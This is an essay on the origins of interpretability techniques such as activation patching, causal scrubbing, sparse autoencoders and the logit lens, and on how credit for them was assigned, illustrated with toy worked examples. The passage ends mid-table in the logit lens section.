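Causal mediation analysis is a statistical method for working out how a cause produces its effect. Suppose a new drug acts on a disease but also gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which affects the disease too. The drug's indirect effect is the part that passes through the aspirin. Its direct effect is what the drug would do if the patients took no more aspirin than before.

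In a neural network, the cause is a change of input and the mediator is some internal part. Let x be the original input, x′ the changed one, and M(x) the activation of the chosen part on x. Let Y(x, m) be the output when the network reads x while the researcher holds that part at the value m. Then:

- Total effect = Y(x′, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))
- Indirect effect = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))
- Direct effect = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x))

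In the toy network, take x = (1, 2, 3), x′ = (5, 3, 4) and P as the mediator. The total effect is 12 − 6 = 6. For the indirect effect, the input is (1, 2, 3) but P is set to 8, so the output is 8 + 3 = 11 and the effect is 5. For the direct effect, the input is (5, 3, 4) but P is held at 3, so the output is 3 + 4 = 7 and the effect is 1.

The two effects add up to the total only because this network only performs addition. If it multiplied P and Q instead, the indirect effect would be 15, the direct effect 3 and the total 23. Parts of real networks often interact this way, so researchers usually can't divide an output neatly among them.

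In 2020 Jesse Vig and others used this method to study gender bias in GPT-2. They gave the model texts such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities it gave to "he" and "she". Then they replaced "nurse" with "man" and measured how much of the change passed through each neuron and attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between tokens). The swap is the same as in the formula, but they measured effects as relative changes in the ratio of the two probabilities, not as differences. They found that most of the bias passed through a small part of the network.

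### Interchange interventions

An indirect effect shows that a part matters, but not what it represents. Atticus Geiger and others at Stanford studied what the parts represent. They wrote an explanation of the network as a simple program, made the same swap in both, and checked whether the two still gave the same answer. They called the swap an interchange intervention.

For the toy network, the correct program computes S = a + b and then adds c, and the proposed explanation is that P stores S. The base input is (1, 2, 3), and the swapped-in value comes from running the input (5, 3, 4). The swap changes both P in the network and S in the program to 8, and both then output 11. A rival program stores only a in the place that corresponds to P and adds b and c afterwards. It gives the right sum on every ordinary input, but after the swap it outputs 5 + 2 + 3 = 10, which doesn't match the network.

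Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network and the program agree. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, the correct program scores 100 percent and the rival scores 50 percent, because the rival's answer is right whenever the two inputs have the same b.

The test is based on the theory of causal abstraction. A simple program is a causal abstraction of a network if intervening on the network and then translating the result into the program's terms always matches translating the intervention first and then carrying it out in the program. The swaps check a weaker condition because they compare only the final outputs.

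Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* traces how the method developed. In 2020 Geiger's group used an early version to explain how language models judge whether one sentence follows from another when the sentences contain negation. For example, "Ann isn't moving" implies "Ann isn't dancing", although "Ann is moving" doesn't imply "Ann is dancing". In 2021 and 2022 the group developed the theory, building on 2019 work by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern, and applied it to harder sentences and to images. By 2021 Jacob Andreas, the MIT researcher who later joked about people reinventing probing, had used the method with two colleagues to look for representations of meaning inside language models.

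### Activation patching after ROME

Researchers know the 2022 paper by Kevin Meng and others as ROME, the name of its editing method. Meng's group wanted to find where GPT-2 stores facts so that they could change them. They ran the model on a statement, ran it again with random noise added to the part that names the subject, and then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which brought back the right answer. They called this causal tracing. In the toy network, noise might turn (5, 3, 4) into (2, 4, 4), which lowers the output from 12 to 10. Restoring P to 8 brings the output back to 12, while restoring Q changes nothing.

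Forum researchers usually describe activation patching as using a second prompt instead of noise. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda explains that the researcher picks a clean prompt and a corrupted prompt that differ in one key detail, runs the model on the corrupted one, and patches in a single activation from the clean run. Researchers often report how much of the gap between the two runs the patch closes. If (5, 3, 4) is the clean input and (1, 2, 3) the corrupted one, patching P raises the output from 6 to 11, which closes five sixths of the gap to the clean output of 12.

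| Method | What the researcher does to the network | What the researcher compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mediation analysis | Gives P the value 8 on input (1, 2, 3) | The output before and after | Indirect effect of 5 |
| Interchange intervention | The same | The outputs of the network and of the program after the swap | 11 and 11, a match |
| Activation patching | The same | The patched output and both ordinary runs | 5/6 of the gap closed |

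All three perform the same operation on the network, and the first and last results are the same measurement on different scales (5, and 5 divided by the total effect of 6). But interchange interventions also add an explicit program, which gives the researcher a prediction that can turn out wrong.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* starts from the problem of how well a whole explanation accounts for what a model does. Its eight authors thought that researchers had mostly answered this with ad hoc checks. Their alternative takes any explanation written in a fixed format and mechanically derives the test from it:

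1. Draw the network as a graph G, in which nodes are computations and arrows show which computation feeds which. Draw the explanation as a simpler graph I, and match each node of I to a node of G.
2. Pick a reference input at random and start at the output, working backwards.
3. For each part that the explanation calls important, pick another random input on which the matching node of I has the same value as on the reference. According to the explanation, the part's activations on the two inputs are interchangeable, so take the activation from the new input. Then do the same for whatever feeds that part, and so on back to the input.
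4. For parts that the explanation leaves out, use their activations on a random input, whatever it is.
5. Compute the output from this mixture, repeat many times, and compare the network's average performance with its normal performance.

If the reference input to the toy network is (1, 2, 3) and the explanation is that P stores a + b and Q stores c, then P may take its activation from (3, 0, 8), because 3 + 0 is also 3, and Q may take its activation from (7, 4, 3), because c is also 3. The output is still 6. If the explanation is instead that P stores only a and b doesn't matter, P may take its activation from (1, 6, 5), and the output becomes 7 + 3 = 10.

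Redwood's team expressed the damage as the percentage of performance recovered. In one of their tests, 100 percent meant that the scrubbed network did as well as the original, and 0 percent meant that it did as badly as it would if the correct answers were shuffled. If the toy inputs are all 0 or 1 and performance is measured by squared error, the wrong explanation produces an average error of 0.5, while shuffled answers produce 1.5. The wrong explanation therefore gets a high score, 1 − 0.5/1.5 or 67 percent, even though it ignores one of the three numbers.

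Researchers had often tested whether a part of a network mattered by setting its activations to zero or to their average. Redwood's team argued that this tests a different claim, since a network may need a part's activations to look normal even if they carry no relevant information. The team instead took replacement values from random other inputs, which keeps the activations looking normal and removes only their connection with the current input.

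Causal scrubbing was tested on two small networks. For a model that checks whether brackets balance, explanations recovered between 72 and 88 percent of the performance, and the most detailed one scored lowest. The other experiment tested induction, where a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B when it next sees A. The usual account of how a two-layer model does this recovered only 35 percent. After several corrections, such as letting the model compare three tokens instead of one, the explanation recovered 86 percent.

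One author later wrote that their biggest regret was thinking they knew what such percentages meant. Buck Shlegeris, who may be the same author, judged that the main contribution was a set of negative results, which led the team to stop working on interpretability a few months later. He gave three reasons why few people had built on the method: it is annoying to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and most interpretability researchers don't put much effort into checking their explanations this way. Another commenter pointed to several groups that had used it on small models. An ACDC author said causal scrubbing had inspired that tool, which automatically searches for the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour.

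### The exchange about the Stanford work

A reader commented under Redwood's post that the method seemed very similar to recent Stanford work. Someone replied that it was "a pretty different algorithm" for a related problem.

Erik Jenner, who was working on a similar framework of his own, disagreed. In both methods, he wrote, an explanation is a graph matched to the network, it makes predictions about what happens when someone replaces activations, and the researcher checks them by doing so. He found four differences:

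- The Stanford explanations had to produce the same kind of output as the network, while Redwood's could produce something simpler.
- The Stanford group measured an imperfect explanation by the largest set of inputs on which it was perfect, while Redwood averaged over all inputs.
- Stanford's swaps could change the values in the explanation, while Redwood allowed only those that left them unchanged.
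- The Stanford group made one swap at a time, and Redwood made them all at once.

He called these "differences in implementation of fundamentally the same idea", and asked what he had missed.

Another commenter then said that a paper Geiger's group had released in January 2023 left only one of the four differences, which was about the swaps a researcher may make. But Jenner now thought this difference was bigger than he had said, because causal scrubbing also makes some swaps that the Stanford method can't. He still suspected that the two methods would mostly accept and reject the same explanations. He later added a note saying that he stood by his main points but that his list hadn't been quite right, and linked to a full comparison.

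The extra swaps come from splitting the network into a tree. When an activation feeds the output by two routes in an ordinary network, both routes receive the same activation. Causal scrubbing makes a copy for each route and can compute the copies from different inputs, so a single output may mix more inputs than any set of swaps in the original network could.

### Explanations on which the methods disagree

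In a 2023 Alignment Forum post, Jenner, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and Egor Zverev compared causal scrubbing, Geiger's method and Jenner's framework, which checks only the immediate effect of each swap. They found that each accepts some explanations that at least one of the others rejects. Garriga-Alonso had also co-written the causal scrubbing post, and the three thanked Geiger for feedback on the comparison.

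One of their examples is a network that reads a single number. Each of its five internal parts checks whether the number lies between 5 and 10, and the output is the majority vote. In a false explanation of this network, two parts check only whether the number is at least 5, two check only whether it is at most 10, and one checks both, with the output being yes when at least four parts output yes. This explanation gives the right answer on every ordinary input.

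Making one swap at a time cannot reveal that the explanation is false. In the network, the four unchanged copies outvote the changed one. In the explanation, all five parts output yes on 7, so changing one still leaves four. On 1 or 18 only two output yes, and changing one raises the count to three at most. The early version of Geiger's method would therefore accept the explanation with a perfect score.

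Causal scrubbing rejects this explanation. Suppose the dataset consists of 1, 7 and 18, so the network normally outputs yes a third of the time. When the reference is 7, the explanation allows the "at least 5" parts to take their activations from 7 or 18, and the "at most 10" parts from 1 or 7. These four parts actually output yes only on 7, so each now independently outputs yes half the time. The fifth part must use 7 and outputs yes. The majority is yes if at least two of the other four parts output yes, which happens 11 times in 16. When the reference is 1 or 18, the output stays no. The scrubbed network therefore outputs yes 11/48 of the time, or 23 percent instead of 33.

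Later versions of Geiger's method allow several swaps at once and also catch this error. The two methods still disagree in other cases, and the toy network shows two where causal scrubbing is more lenient. In one possible explanation, P stores the pair (a, b), Q stores c, and the output stores all three numbers. Causal scrubbing then replaces P's activation only with activations from inputs that have the same a and b, so nothing ever changes and the explanation gets a perfect score, though it doesn't mention addition. The explanation fails under an interchange intervention, because after the swap its output is the list (5, 3, 3) and the network's is 11.

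The other problem is that causal scrubbing compares averages, so errors can cancel. If the researcher measured the toy network's output instead of its error, the claim that b doesn't matter would pass, because replacing b with a random value makes some sums too high and others too low, and the average stays the same.

Splitting the network into a tree, by contrast, can make causal scrubbing reject explanations that the Stanford method accepts. It can also make the time needed to compute one scrubbed output grow exponentially with the size of the explanation, whereas one swap in the unsplit network takes time proportional to the network's size.

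The tree changes both the computation required and the results, so causal scrubbing is a different method from the Stanford one, not just a different description of it. The operation inside it is not new, since Redwood's resampling ablation is the same swap as Geiger's interchange intervention. Jenner and his co-authors expected the methods to often give similar results in practice, and Jenner himself regarded the particular combinations of ingredients as largely historical accidents. The three worked mostly with constructed examples, so how often the methods disagree on real language models is an open question.

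Redwood deserves credit for using causal scrubbing to test every part of an explanation at once, with as many different inputs as the explanation allows. Shlegeris described causal scrubbing's core contribution as a single number for a whole explanation, which requires making every swap at the same time. That description is too generous, since interchange intervention accuracy is also a single number.

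### How ROME came to have the credit for activation patching

The clearest misattribution is in a popular guide Nanda wrote in 2022, which credited activation patching to the ROME paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Vig's and Geiger's groups had both applied it to neural networks two years earlier. Their preprints appeared in spring 2020, too close together for either group to have got the idea from the other's. This looks like what Merton called a multiple, an independent discovery by more than one group, and it happened within academia before the forums were involved.

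In the ROME paper, Meng's group presented their tracing as a use of causal mediation analysis and cited Vig, so the paper isn't to blame for the misplaced credit. The mistake came later, when a beginners' guide credited the paper from which its author's community had learned of the technique.

Saphra and Wiegreffe also point out that the same guide classified activation patching as mechanistic interpretability but did not include ROME, the work it credited with the technique. They take this as a sign that "mechanistic" had come to name a community rather than a method.

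A misattribution in a guide probably does more harm than one in a paper, because newcomers read the guide first and have no reason to doubt it. It can also hide useful work. Someone who traces patching back only to ROME will learn to look for the parts of a model that matter, but may miss Geiger's practice of writing down what each part is supposed to represent and testing that.

ROME and Nanda deserve credit for popularising the technique. But popularising a method is different from inventing it, and the guide could have acknowledged both in one line.

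### What Redwood's authors knew and cited

In its related work section, Redwood Research compares causal scrubbing with tests that remove parts of a network, the ROME paper's causal tracing, and work on "heuristic explanations" by ARC, the Alignment Research Center. It does not mention Vig or Geiger there. In the acknowledgements, Redwood says the method was strongly inspired by a study of how GPT-2 works out which person in a sentence receives something, and thanks more than a dozen people, including Casper and Nanda.

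*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, already had the same three topics under related work, so the omission was not a last-minute cut. The draft advertises a training programme with a deadline of 8 November.

In February 2023 a reader raised the matter again in a comment on Casper's *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (2023), which accused the safety community of reinventing academic ideas. The reader quoted the Stanford group's summary and suggested that causal scrubbing might be "another example of duplicated effort / rediscovery". One of the people behind causal scrubbing replied that they had been quite familiar with Geiger's work before writing the causal scrubbing post and thought it was different in important ways. They said they had forgotten to cite it and hoped to fix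 that in a forthcoming arXiv paper.

This frank answer settles whether Redwood's team knew the earlier literature, which is usually the hardest question. They did, and the missing citation was an oversight. It remains unclear whether they knew the Stanford papers when they had the idea or only when they wrote it up. Jenner and his co-authors wrote that the different lines of work had developed "mostly independently", and Redwood's team named other inspirations. There is no sign that they took the method from Stanford. "Rediscovery" is probably right for the basic approach, as long as it doesn't suggest that the team was still unaware of the earlier work when it published.

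The omission also made the post look more original. Its authors contrast causal scrubbing with "previous approaches that were specific to particular applications", and they list a formal notion of an interpretability hypothesis as their first contribution. Geiger's group already had a general method and a formal notion of an explanation. Redwood's authors could have defended their contribution in a paragraph on the tree and the simultaneous swaps. Jenner and his co-authors provided that discussion some months later, at much greater length.

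The post's related-work section still doesn't mention the Stanford papers, though a comment now links to the comparison. By Olah's rule about being open to correction, the authors did well in the discussion but less well in the text that people cite. Even Dan H's rule, which lets informal posts skip a literature review if nobody is meant to cite them, wouldn't excuse the gap, because the authors had provided a reference for citing the post.

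### Whether a more general theory takes over the credit

Academic researchers have since absorbed causal scrubbing into their own theory. In the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, Geiger and his co-authors (2025) extend causal abstraction and present it as a common language for about ten methods, including activation patching, causal mediation analysis, causal tracing, causal scrubbing, sparse autoencoders and steering. In January 2023 the group had used stronger wording, calling some other methods, including mediation analysis and circuit-based explanations, "special cases" of causal abstraction analysis.

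Even if causal scrubbing is a case of causal abstraction, that doesn't make the people who developed causal abstraction its inventors. Kepler's laws of planetary motion follow approximately from Newton's law of gravitation, but astronomers still credit Kepler with them. If credit for a special case went to whoever developed the general theory, Geiger's group would also lose credit to Beckers and Halpern, on whose definitions they built, and Vig would lose his to whoever first wrote down a general theory of causes.

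The theory covered causal scrubbing only after Redwood had published it. An earlier theory would have a stronger claim to priority if a competent reader could have derived the method from it without a new idea. Geiger's 2020 and 2021 papers meet this standard for the basic swap and for comparing a network with a simple program, but not for the tree, because the Stanford method has no such step.

A unifying theory does deserve credit for showing how the methods are related, which can save people a lot of duplicated work. Jenner thought causal abstraction was a promising way to do this, though he also saw room for other frameworks. Being absorbed into a larger theory can also help the smaller method, because a student who starts from the journal paper will find causal scrubbing in a peer-reviewed account of the field, alongside work its developers had forgotten to mention.

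## An old technique put to a new use: sparse dictionary learning

Geiger and his co-authors include sparse autoencoders in their general theory, but the underlying technique, sparse dictionary learning, is much older than that theory or the forums. Neuroscientists developed it in the 1990s to study vision, and NLP researchers later applied it to word meanings. In December 2022 a forum report described applying a very simple version to a language model, with mixed results, and two papers reported more success in autumn 2023. The later researchers don't claim to have invented the technique, so the credit in question is for applying it to language models.

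### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a layer with two neurons has to store three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

- d1 = (1, 0)
- d2 = (−0.5, 0.87)
- d3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

A text with feature 1 at strength 2 gives the activations (2, 0). In this example of superposition, all three features affect the first neuron and two of them affect the second, so neither neuron has a clear meaning of its own.

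A sparse autoencoder has to get from the two activations, h, back to the three strengths, f. It also computes a reconstruction of the activations, ĥ:

f = ReLU(W_e(h − b) + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b

W_e and W_d are grids of weights, b and b_e are constants, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of W_d is one direction in the dictionary and has length one. Training adjusts the weights and constants to make this loss small, averaged over many activations:

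loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ × (f1 + f2 + f3 + …)

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term, the L1 penalty, grows with the total strength of the active features, and λ sets how much it counts.

In the example, let the encoder and decoder both use the three true directions, with all constants at zero. The dot products of (2, 0) with the directions are 2, −1 and −1, so ReLU leaves the strengths (2, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is exact. The strengths (3, 1, 1) would also give (2, 0), because the three directions add up to zero. But with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.2 for (2, 0, 0) and 0.5 for (3, 1, 1), so training favours the one that uses a single feature.

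The method depends on few features being active at once. If features 1 and 2 both have strength 2, the activations are (1, 1.73) and the same encoder gives (1, 1, 0), half the true strengths.

The penalty also makes the estimated strengths too low. Even when only feature 1 is active, a strength of 1.95 gives a slightly lower loss than the true value of 2. With λ = 1, the best strength is 1.5. Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic call this effect shrinkage and tried a penalty that stops growing once a feature is strongly active. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, limit the number of active features directly, a method they took from a 2013 paper by Makhzani and Frey.

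### From photographs to transformers

Most histories start with work that Bruno Olshausen and David Field published in 1996. They looked for a set of small patterns that would let them build any patch of a natural photograph by adding up a few. Training produced edges at particular places and angles, much like the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Their loss already combined a reconstruction error with a penalty for using many patterns.

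In 2015 Faruqui and other NLP researchers applied the idea to word vectors, such as those from word2vec. In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and others gave a reason why it should work for words with several meanings. The vector for "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for a piece of clothing, a drawn match and the act of fastening. They called this sum a superposition and recovered the separate senses by sparse coding, with a dictionary of about 2,000 directions.

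Subramanian and others trained a sparse autoencoder on word vectors in 2018 and called the result SPINE. Human judges found its dimensions easier to interpret than those of the original vectors. Interpretability researchers later used the same kind of network on language model activations, which change with context, whereas a word vector is the same in every sentence.

In 2021, Yun, Chen, Olshausen and LeCun applied dictionary learning to the activations of a 12-layer transformer, where the numbers representing a word depend on its context. Their paper's title describes these activations as a "linear superposition of transformer factors".

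In September 2022 Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition*, which showed that small networks learn to store more features than they have neurons when the features are sparse. It listed three ways to deal with this: train models that have no superposition, use dictionary learning to find the features afterwards, or combine the two.

### Casper's complaint about the name

Superposition was the longest example in Stephen Casper's 2023 charge of reinvention. He pointed out that Bengio and others had written about "entanglement" in neural networks in 2012 and that a large literature had followed. Arora's group had used both "polysemous" and "superposition" before the safety community did, and Thorpe had described in 1989 how a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons. Casper thought Olah's 2017 and 2020 articles hardly engaged with the work on entanglement, but he found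 Anthropic's 2022 discussion much more thorough. He argued that two groups were therefore studying the same problem under different names.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), Anthropic's paper on sparse autoencoders, distinguishes disentanglement from superposition. Research on disentanglement usually looks for as many factors as the space has dimensions, while in superposition there are more features than dimensions. For example, if two features lie along (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) in a space of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features. Rotating the axes separates these two features completely, but no rotation can give each of three features its own axis in two dimensions.

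The same paper also shows how a neuron can mix features without any superposition. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron turns on only for feature A, the model predicts the next token with certainty when A is present and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it turns on for A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron. This result and earlier failed attempts persuaded Anthropic's team to stop trying to build models whose neurons each had one meaning.

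Casper was right about the vocabulary and the neglected literature, but "entanglement" and "superposition" are different problems, because a method that can solve the first may be unable to solve the second. His case is stronger if the comparison is with the work of Arora and Thorpe, which in both cases involved more concepts than dimensions. Anthropic added experiments showing when a network arranges its features this way.

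### A scrappy report and its replications

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company, when they posted its interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They took their problem from Anthropic's toy models and their technique from the sparse coding literature, citing Olshausen and Field.

Most of the report concerns synthetic data. The team generated activations by adding up a few directions at a time from a known list, which had twice as many directions as the space had dimensions. Some directions were used more often than others, and some tended to appear together. The team then trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations alone and compared each true direction with the most similar one it had learned.

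The learned directions matched the true ones almost perfectly over a range of λ spanning nearly a factor of ten, and making the dictionary up to eight times larger than necessary did little harm. This surprised the team, who had thought they might need a more sophisticated algorithm to stop the autoencoder from reconstructing the activations well with the wrong directions. They cited a textbook that already contained a proof of a similar result.

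They then trained autoencoders on a six-layer language model of their own. Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so they judged the dictionary's size by indirect signs. For example, a dictionary that is too large should contain features that never activate. These signs all looked different than they had on the toy data. The team offered "very weak, tentative evidence" of more than 100,000 features in a model whose activations had 256 numbers.

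Sharkey later regretted publishing this figure, because many people read too much into it. He also called it "pretty silly" to have divided the penalty by the dictionary size, which had made good settings harder to find, and he suspected that the autoencoders had not trained for long enough. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge's *Minor sparse coding update*, slides posted in April 2023, describes work from January and February on a tiny language model. This time the results looked like those on toy data. The team estimated that about 600 features were easy to label, including one for the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr".

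Conjecture's code was proprietary, so other people on the forum wrote their own. A replication of the toy results appeared on 2 June 2023, and one on small transformers two weeks later. By mid-July, another post had reported that the features scored better than alternatives on an automated test of interpretability. Three of the people who did this work, Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Smith and Robert Huben, then wrote a paper with Aidan Ewart and Sharkey.

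### Two papers in the autumn of 2023

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues released the preprint *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in September 2023. They used two existing models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have about 70 million and 410 million parameters. To measure interpretability, they had GPT-4 describe each feature from examples of text, then had GPT-3.5 use that description to predict how strongly the feature would respond to other text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

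Sparse autoencoder features scored well above neurons, random directions and the directions from two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last one. The team could also change the name a model fills in at the end of a sentence by patching fewer features than one of the standard methods required. But the dictionaries lost information. When the team replaced one layer's activations with the reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

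Anthropic's paper came out on 4 October. Bricken's team used a much smaller model, with one layer and 512 neurons, and trained on far more data. They focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features, 168 of which did not activate on any of 100 million examples. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training text but 81 percent of the tokens that activate the feature. No single neuron responds similarly.

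One of the paper's authors scored 162 features and neurons out of 14 without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. This was a small test with a single rater, but larger automated tests gave consistent results. The features accounted for 79 percent of what the layer contributed to the model's predictions, and those in the largest dictionary accounted for 94.5 percent.

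| | Conjecture, December 2022 | Cunningham and colleagues, September 2023 | Bricken and colleagues, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Six layers, trained for the purpose | Existing models with 6 and 24 layers | One layer, trained for the purpose |
| Activations used | Neurons within a layer | Mainly the running total passed between layers | Neurons within a layer |
| Training data for the autoencoder | Toy data and real activations | 5 to 50 million activations | 8 billion activations |
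| Main result | True features recovered, on toy data only | More interpretable features than four alternatives | More interpretable features than neurons; 79 percent of the layer's contribution |

### What "independently investigated" can mean

Cunningham and colleagues write that they are "building on" the forum report and that it motivated their work. This is unsurprising, since Sharkey co-wrote both the report and their paper. They also cite Yun's group and Olshausen and Field, but not the work on word vectors.

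Anthropic's paper is harder to read. In the introduction, Bricken and colleagues mention "interim reports which independently investigated the sparse autoencoder approach" in response to the toy models paper. Four pieces of evidence bear on that sentence:

- Conjecture's report opens by thanking Trenton Bricken, later the first author of Anthropic's paper, for helpful comments.
- Its appendix tests a finding from a 2022 paper by Bricken and others, that autoencoders trained on noisy inputs learn sparse features.
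- In a comment under the report, a researcher at Anthropic wrote that a team there had been working on "very similar things", also with autoencoders.
- The forum replication of June 2023 says that Bricken had already replicated the toy results at Anthropic.

The two groups were therefore in contact before either had published a full paper, and Bricken knew about Conjecture's results. Because the sentence is about the interim reports, it is reasonable to say that Conjecture and the forum researchers investigated separately from Anthropic. But "independently" would be wrong if it meant that neither group knew of the other.

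It is less clear whether Anthropic would have chosen sparse autoencoders without the report. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Bricken "initially implemented and advocated for" them, but the statement gives no date. The comment under the report suggests that Anthropic was already using them, and Bricken's 2022 paper shows an earlier interest in the subject. The report could still have influenced the choice, since the comment appeared after it and Bricken had given feedback before it came out. Dated code or notes from Anthropic might settle the question, as Moreau's February code did in the invented case, but they are not public.

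The paper gives explicit credit, but only after the introduction. Bricken's team say that their autoencoder is similar to Sharkey's. In the related work section, they write that Sharkey's group "deserve credit for focusing on dictionary learning and especially the sparse autoencoder approach", which Anthropic was exploring as one of several options. This acknowledgement is more generous than most in these disputes.

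The related-work section also wrongly says that Sharkey's group found a large set of features in a one-layer transformer, when both of the group's language models had six layers. The error makes the forum report look more like Anthropic's experiment, and more successful on real models, than it was. The section also omits the toy data, where the method had clearly worked.

The people with the most reason to complain about credit did not do so. In *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (October 2023), one of Cunningham's co-authors, evidently Robert Huben, wrote that both teams "follow the lead" of Conjecture's report, but that he didn't know how directly it had inspired Anthropic. He thought both teams were pleasantly surprised to have replicated each other. Sharkey called the two papers "parallel works" that used the method in his post, and estimated that the post had sped up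 this line of research by 0.1 to 4 months.

Sharkey's estimate fits Merton's account of multiple discovery. Once Anthropic had publicly explained the problem and suggested dictionary learning, several groups with similar tools were likely to try it. One forum reader used the term "multiple discovery" for the two papers.

### Which links later writers drop

Confusion over credit began almost at once. In LessWrong's review of the best posts of 2022, a reviewer described either the forum report or Cunningham's paper as a reproduction of Anthropic's results. A reply pointed out that the timing and contents ruled this out. The reviewer apologised for confusing the order, and was "more impressed" with the earlier work after learning the correct order.

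Nobody seems to have counted how later papers cite this chain of work, so a few examples can only illustrate which sources are easily left out. In a paper on Meta's Llama 3, the interpretability company Goodfire cites the forum report first and Cunningham's paper second for sparse autoencoders, though it names Sharkey as the report's only author. An ICLR paper on evaluating the method starts much earlier, with Olshausen and Field, continues through Faruqui, Arora and Yun, and then cites Cunningham's paper but not the forum report. Saphra and Wiegreffe don't cite the report for the method either.

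*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) begins its account with Anthropic's own result from eight months earlier. Hoagy Cunningham, one of the forum researchers, had joined Anthropic before co-writing the 2024 paper, so crediting Anthropic for that paper also credits him.

Inconsistent dates and author names make the record harder to follow. Cunningham's group cite the forum report as a 2023 work, the same year as the papers it preceded by nine months. ICLR published their paper with the authors in a different order, so "Cunningham et al. 2023" and Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) are the same work. A citation count under only one of these names will miss some of the paper's citations.

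Once an idea is widely used, writers eventually stop citing anyone for it, which Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, for example, introduces sparse autoencoders as a familiar tool and gives no origin for them. This is a kind of success for the idea, but it also means that the credit usually stays with whoever was best known when people last cited someone.

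### Where the method stands in 2026

The value of having been early depends on how useful sparse autoencoders turn out to be. Templeton's team extended them from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models, and Gao's team at OpenAI studied how their behaviour changes with size. As of 2026, Anthropic describes them as a valuable tool for characterizing safety-related behaviour, such as signs that a model has detected that it is being tested.

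The same update describes two practical problems. Even a short transcript can produce thousands or millions of feature activations, and many features are "boring" because they track syntax or particular words. The researchers tried averaging the activations over a whole turn before training the autoencoder. A language model acting as judge preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77 percent of the time. But it identified the right turn from a set of ten only 74 percent of the time with averaged features, compared with 95 percent with ordinary ones.

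These are the views of a company that has invested in the method for years. Sharkey himself listed more basic doubts after the 2023 papers. He thought the features were probably too fine-grained and might not be the ones the model uses, and that a list of features doesn't explain how they interact. In March 2024 a forum post reported that sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board features in a model trained on the game Othello. The wording of one sentence in Anthropic's introduction might have caused much more argument if the method had fully solved superposition.

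### What a new use adds

A researcher in 2019 could have trained SPINE's autoencoder on the activations of a transformer layer without any new mathematics. This would have produced a list of directions, some of them easy to label. But the researcher would not have known whether the model used them, since patterns in the text can produce easily labeled directions even if they have no effect on the rest of the network.

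Bricken and colleagues tested for this. Their autoencoder was trained only on the model's activations, so a feature's effect on the output is separate evidence. When they turned off the Arabic feature, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text, and when they held it at a high value, the model produced Arabic. They also trained an autoencoder on the activations of the language model after scrambling its weights. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, and the team could not make much sense of the rest. Neither check has an obvious equivalent for a fixed list of word vectors.

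Extending the technique from word vectors to language models therefore took little invention, and the experiment was a much larger step. Anyone who had read both SPINE and the toy models paper could have proposed it, so the proposal alone deserves little credit. It was uncertain whether the technique would work, and even Conjecture's team had not expected the simplest version to succeed on toy data.

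When a paper puts an old technique to a new use, leaving out earlier work on that use matters more than leaving out the technique's origins. Omitting Olshausen and Field does little harm, since almost nobody would think that a 2023 paper had invented sparse coding. Omitting Yun's group is worse, because they had already applied dictionary learning to a transformer. Conjecture cited Olshausen and Field but neither Yun nor the work on word vectors, which made its report look more novel. Cunningham's group cited Yun nine months later, and Anthropic's paper covered both Yun and the work on word vectors.

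## Credit through a name: the logit lens

Later writers often leave out the forum report on sparse autoencoders, but they usually credit the source of the logit lens. In August 2020, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist described this way of reading a language model's intermediate predictions in a LessWrong post titled *interpreting GPT* and subtitled "the logit lens". A commenter guessed that academics cite it more than any other LessWrong post, though nobody in the thread offered figures. The same commenter had found an academic paper that used essentially the same technique some months before the post.

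### Reading a middle layer

Each layer of a language model adds something to the activations. After the last layer, the model multiplies them by a grid of weights called the unembedding matrix, W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score (its logit). The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. The lens applies these final steps to the activations h after an earlier layer ℓ:

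prediction at layer ℓ = softmax(W_U × LayerNorm(h_ℓ))

The logit lens applies LayerNorm, a rescaling that the model also performs before its own last step. The lens's output is what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

Take a toy model with two activations per token and a vocabulary of three tokens. The rows of W_U are (2, 0) for "million", (1, 1) for "billion" and (0, 2) for a comma. The model has just read "a model with 175". Without the rescaling, the lens gives:

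| After layer | Activations | "million" | "billion" | comma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 67% | 24% | 9% |
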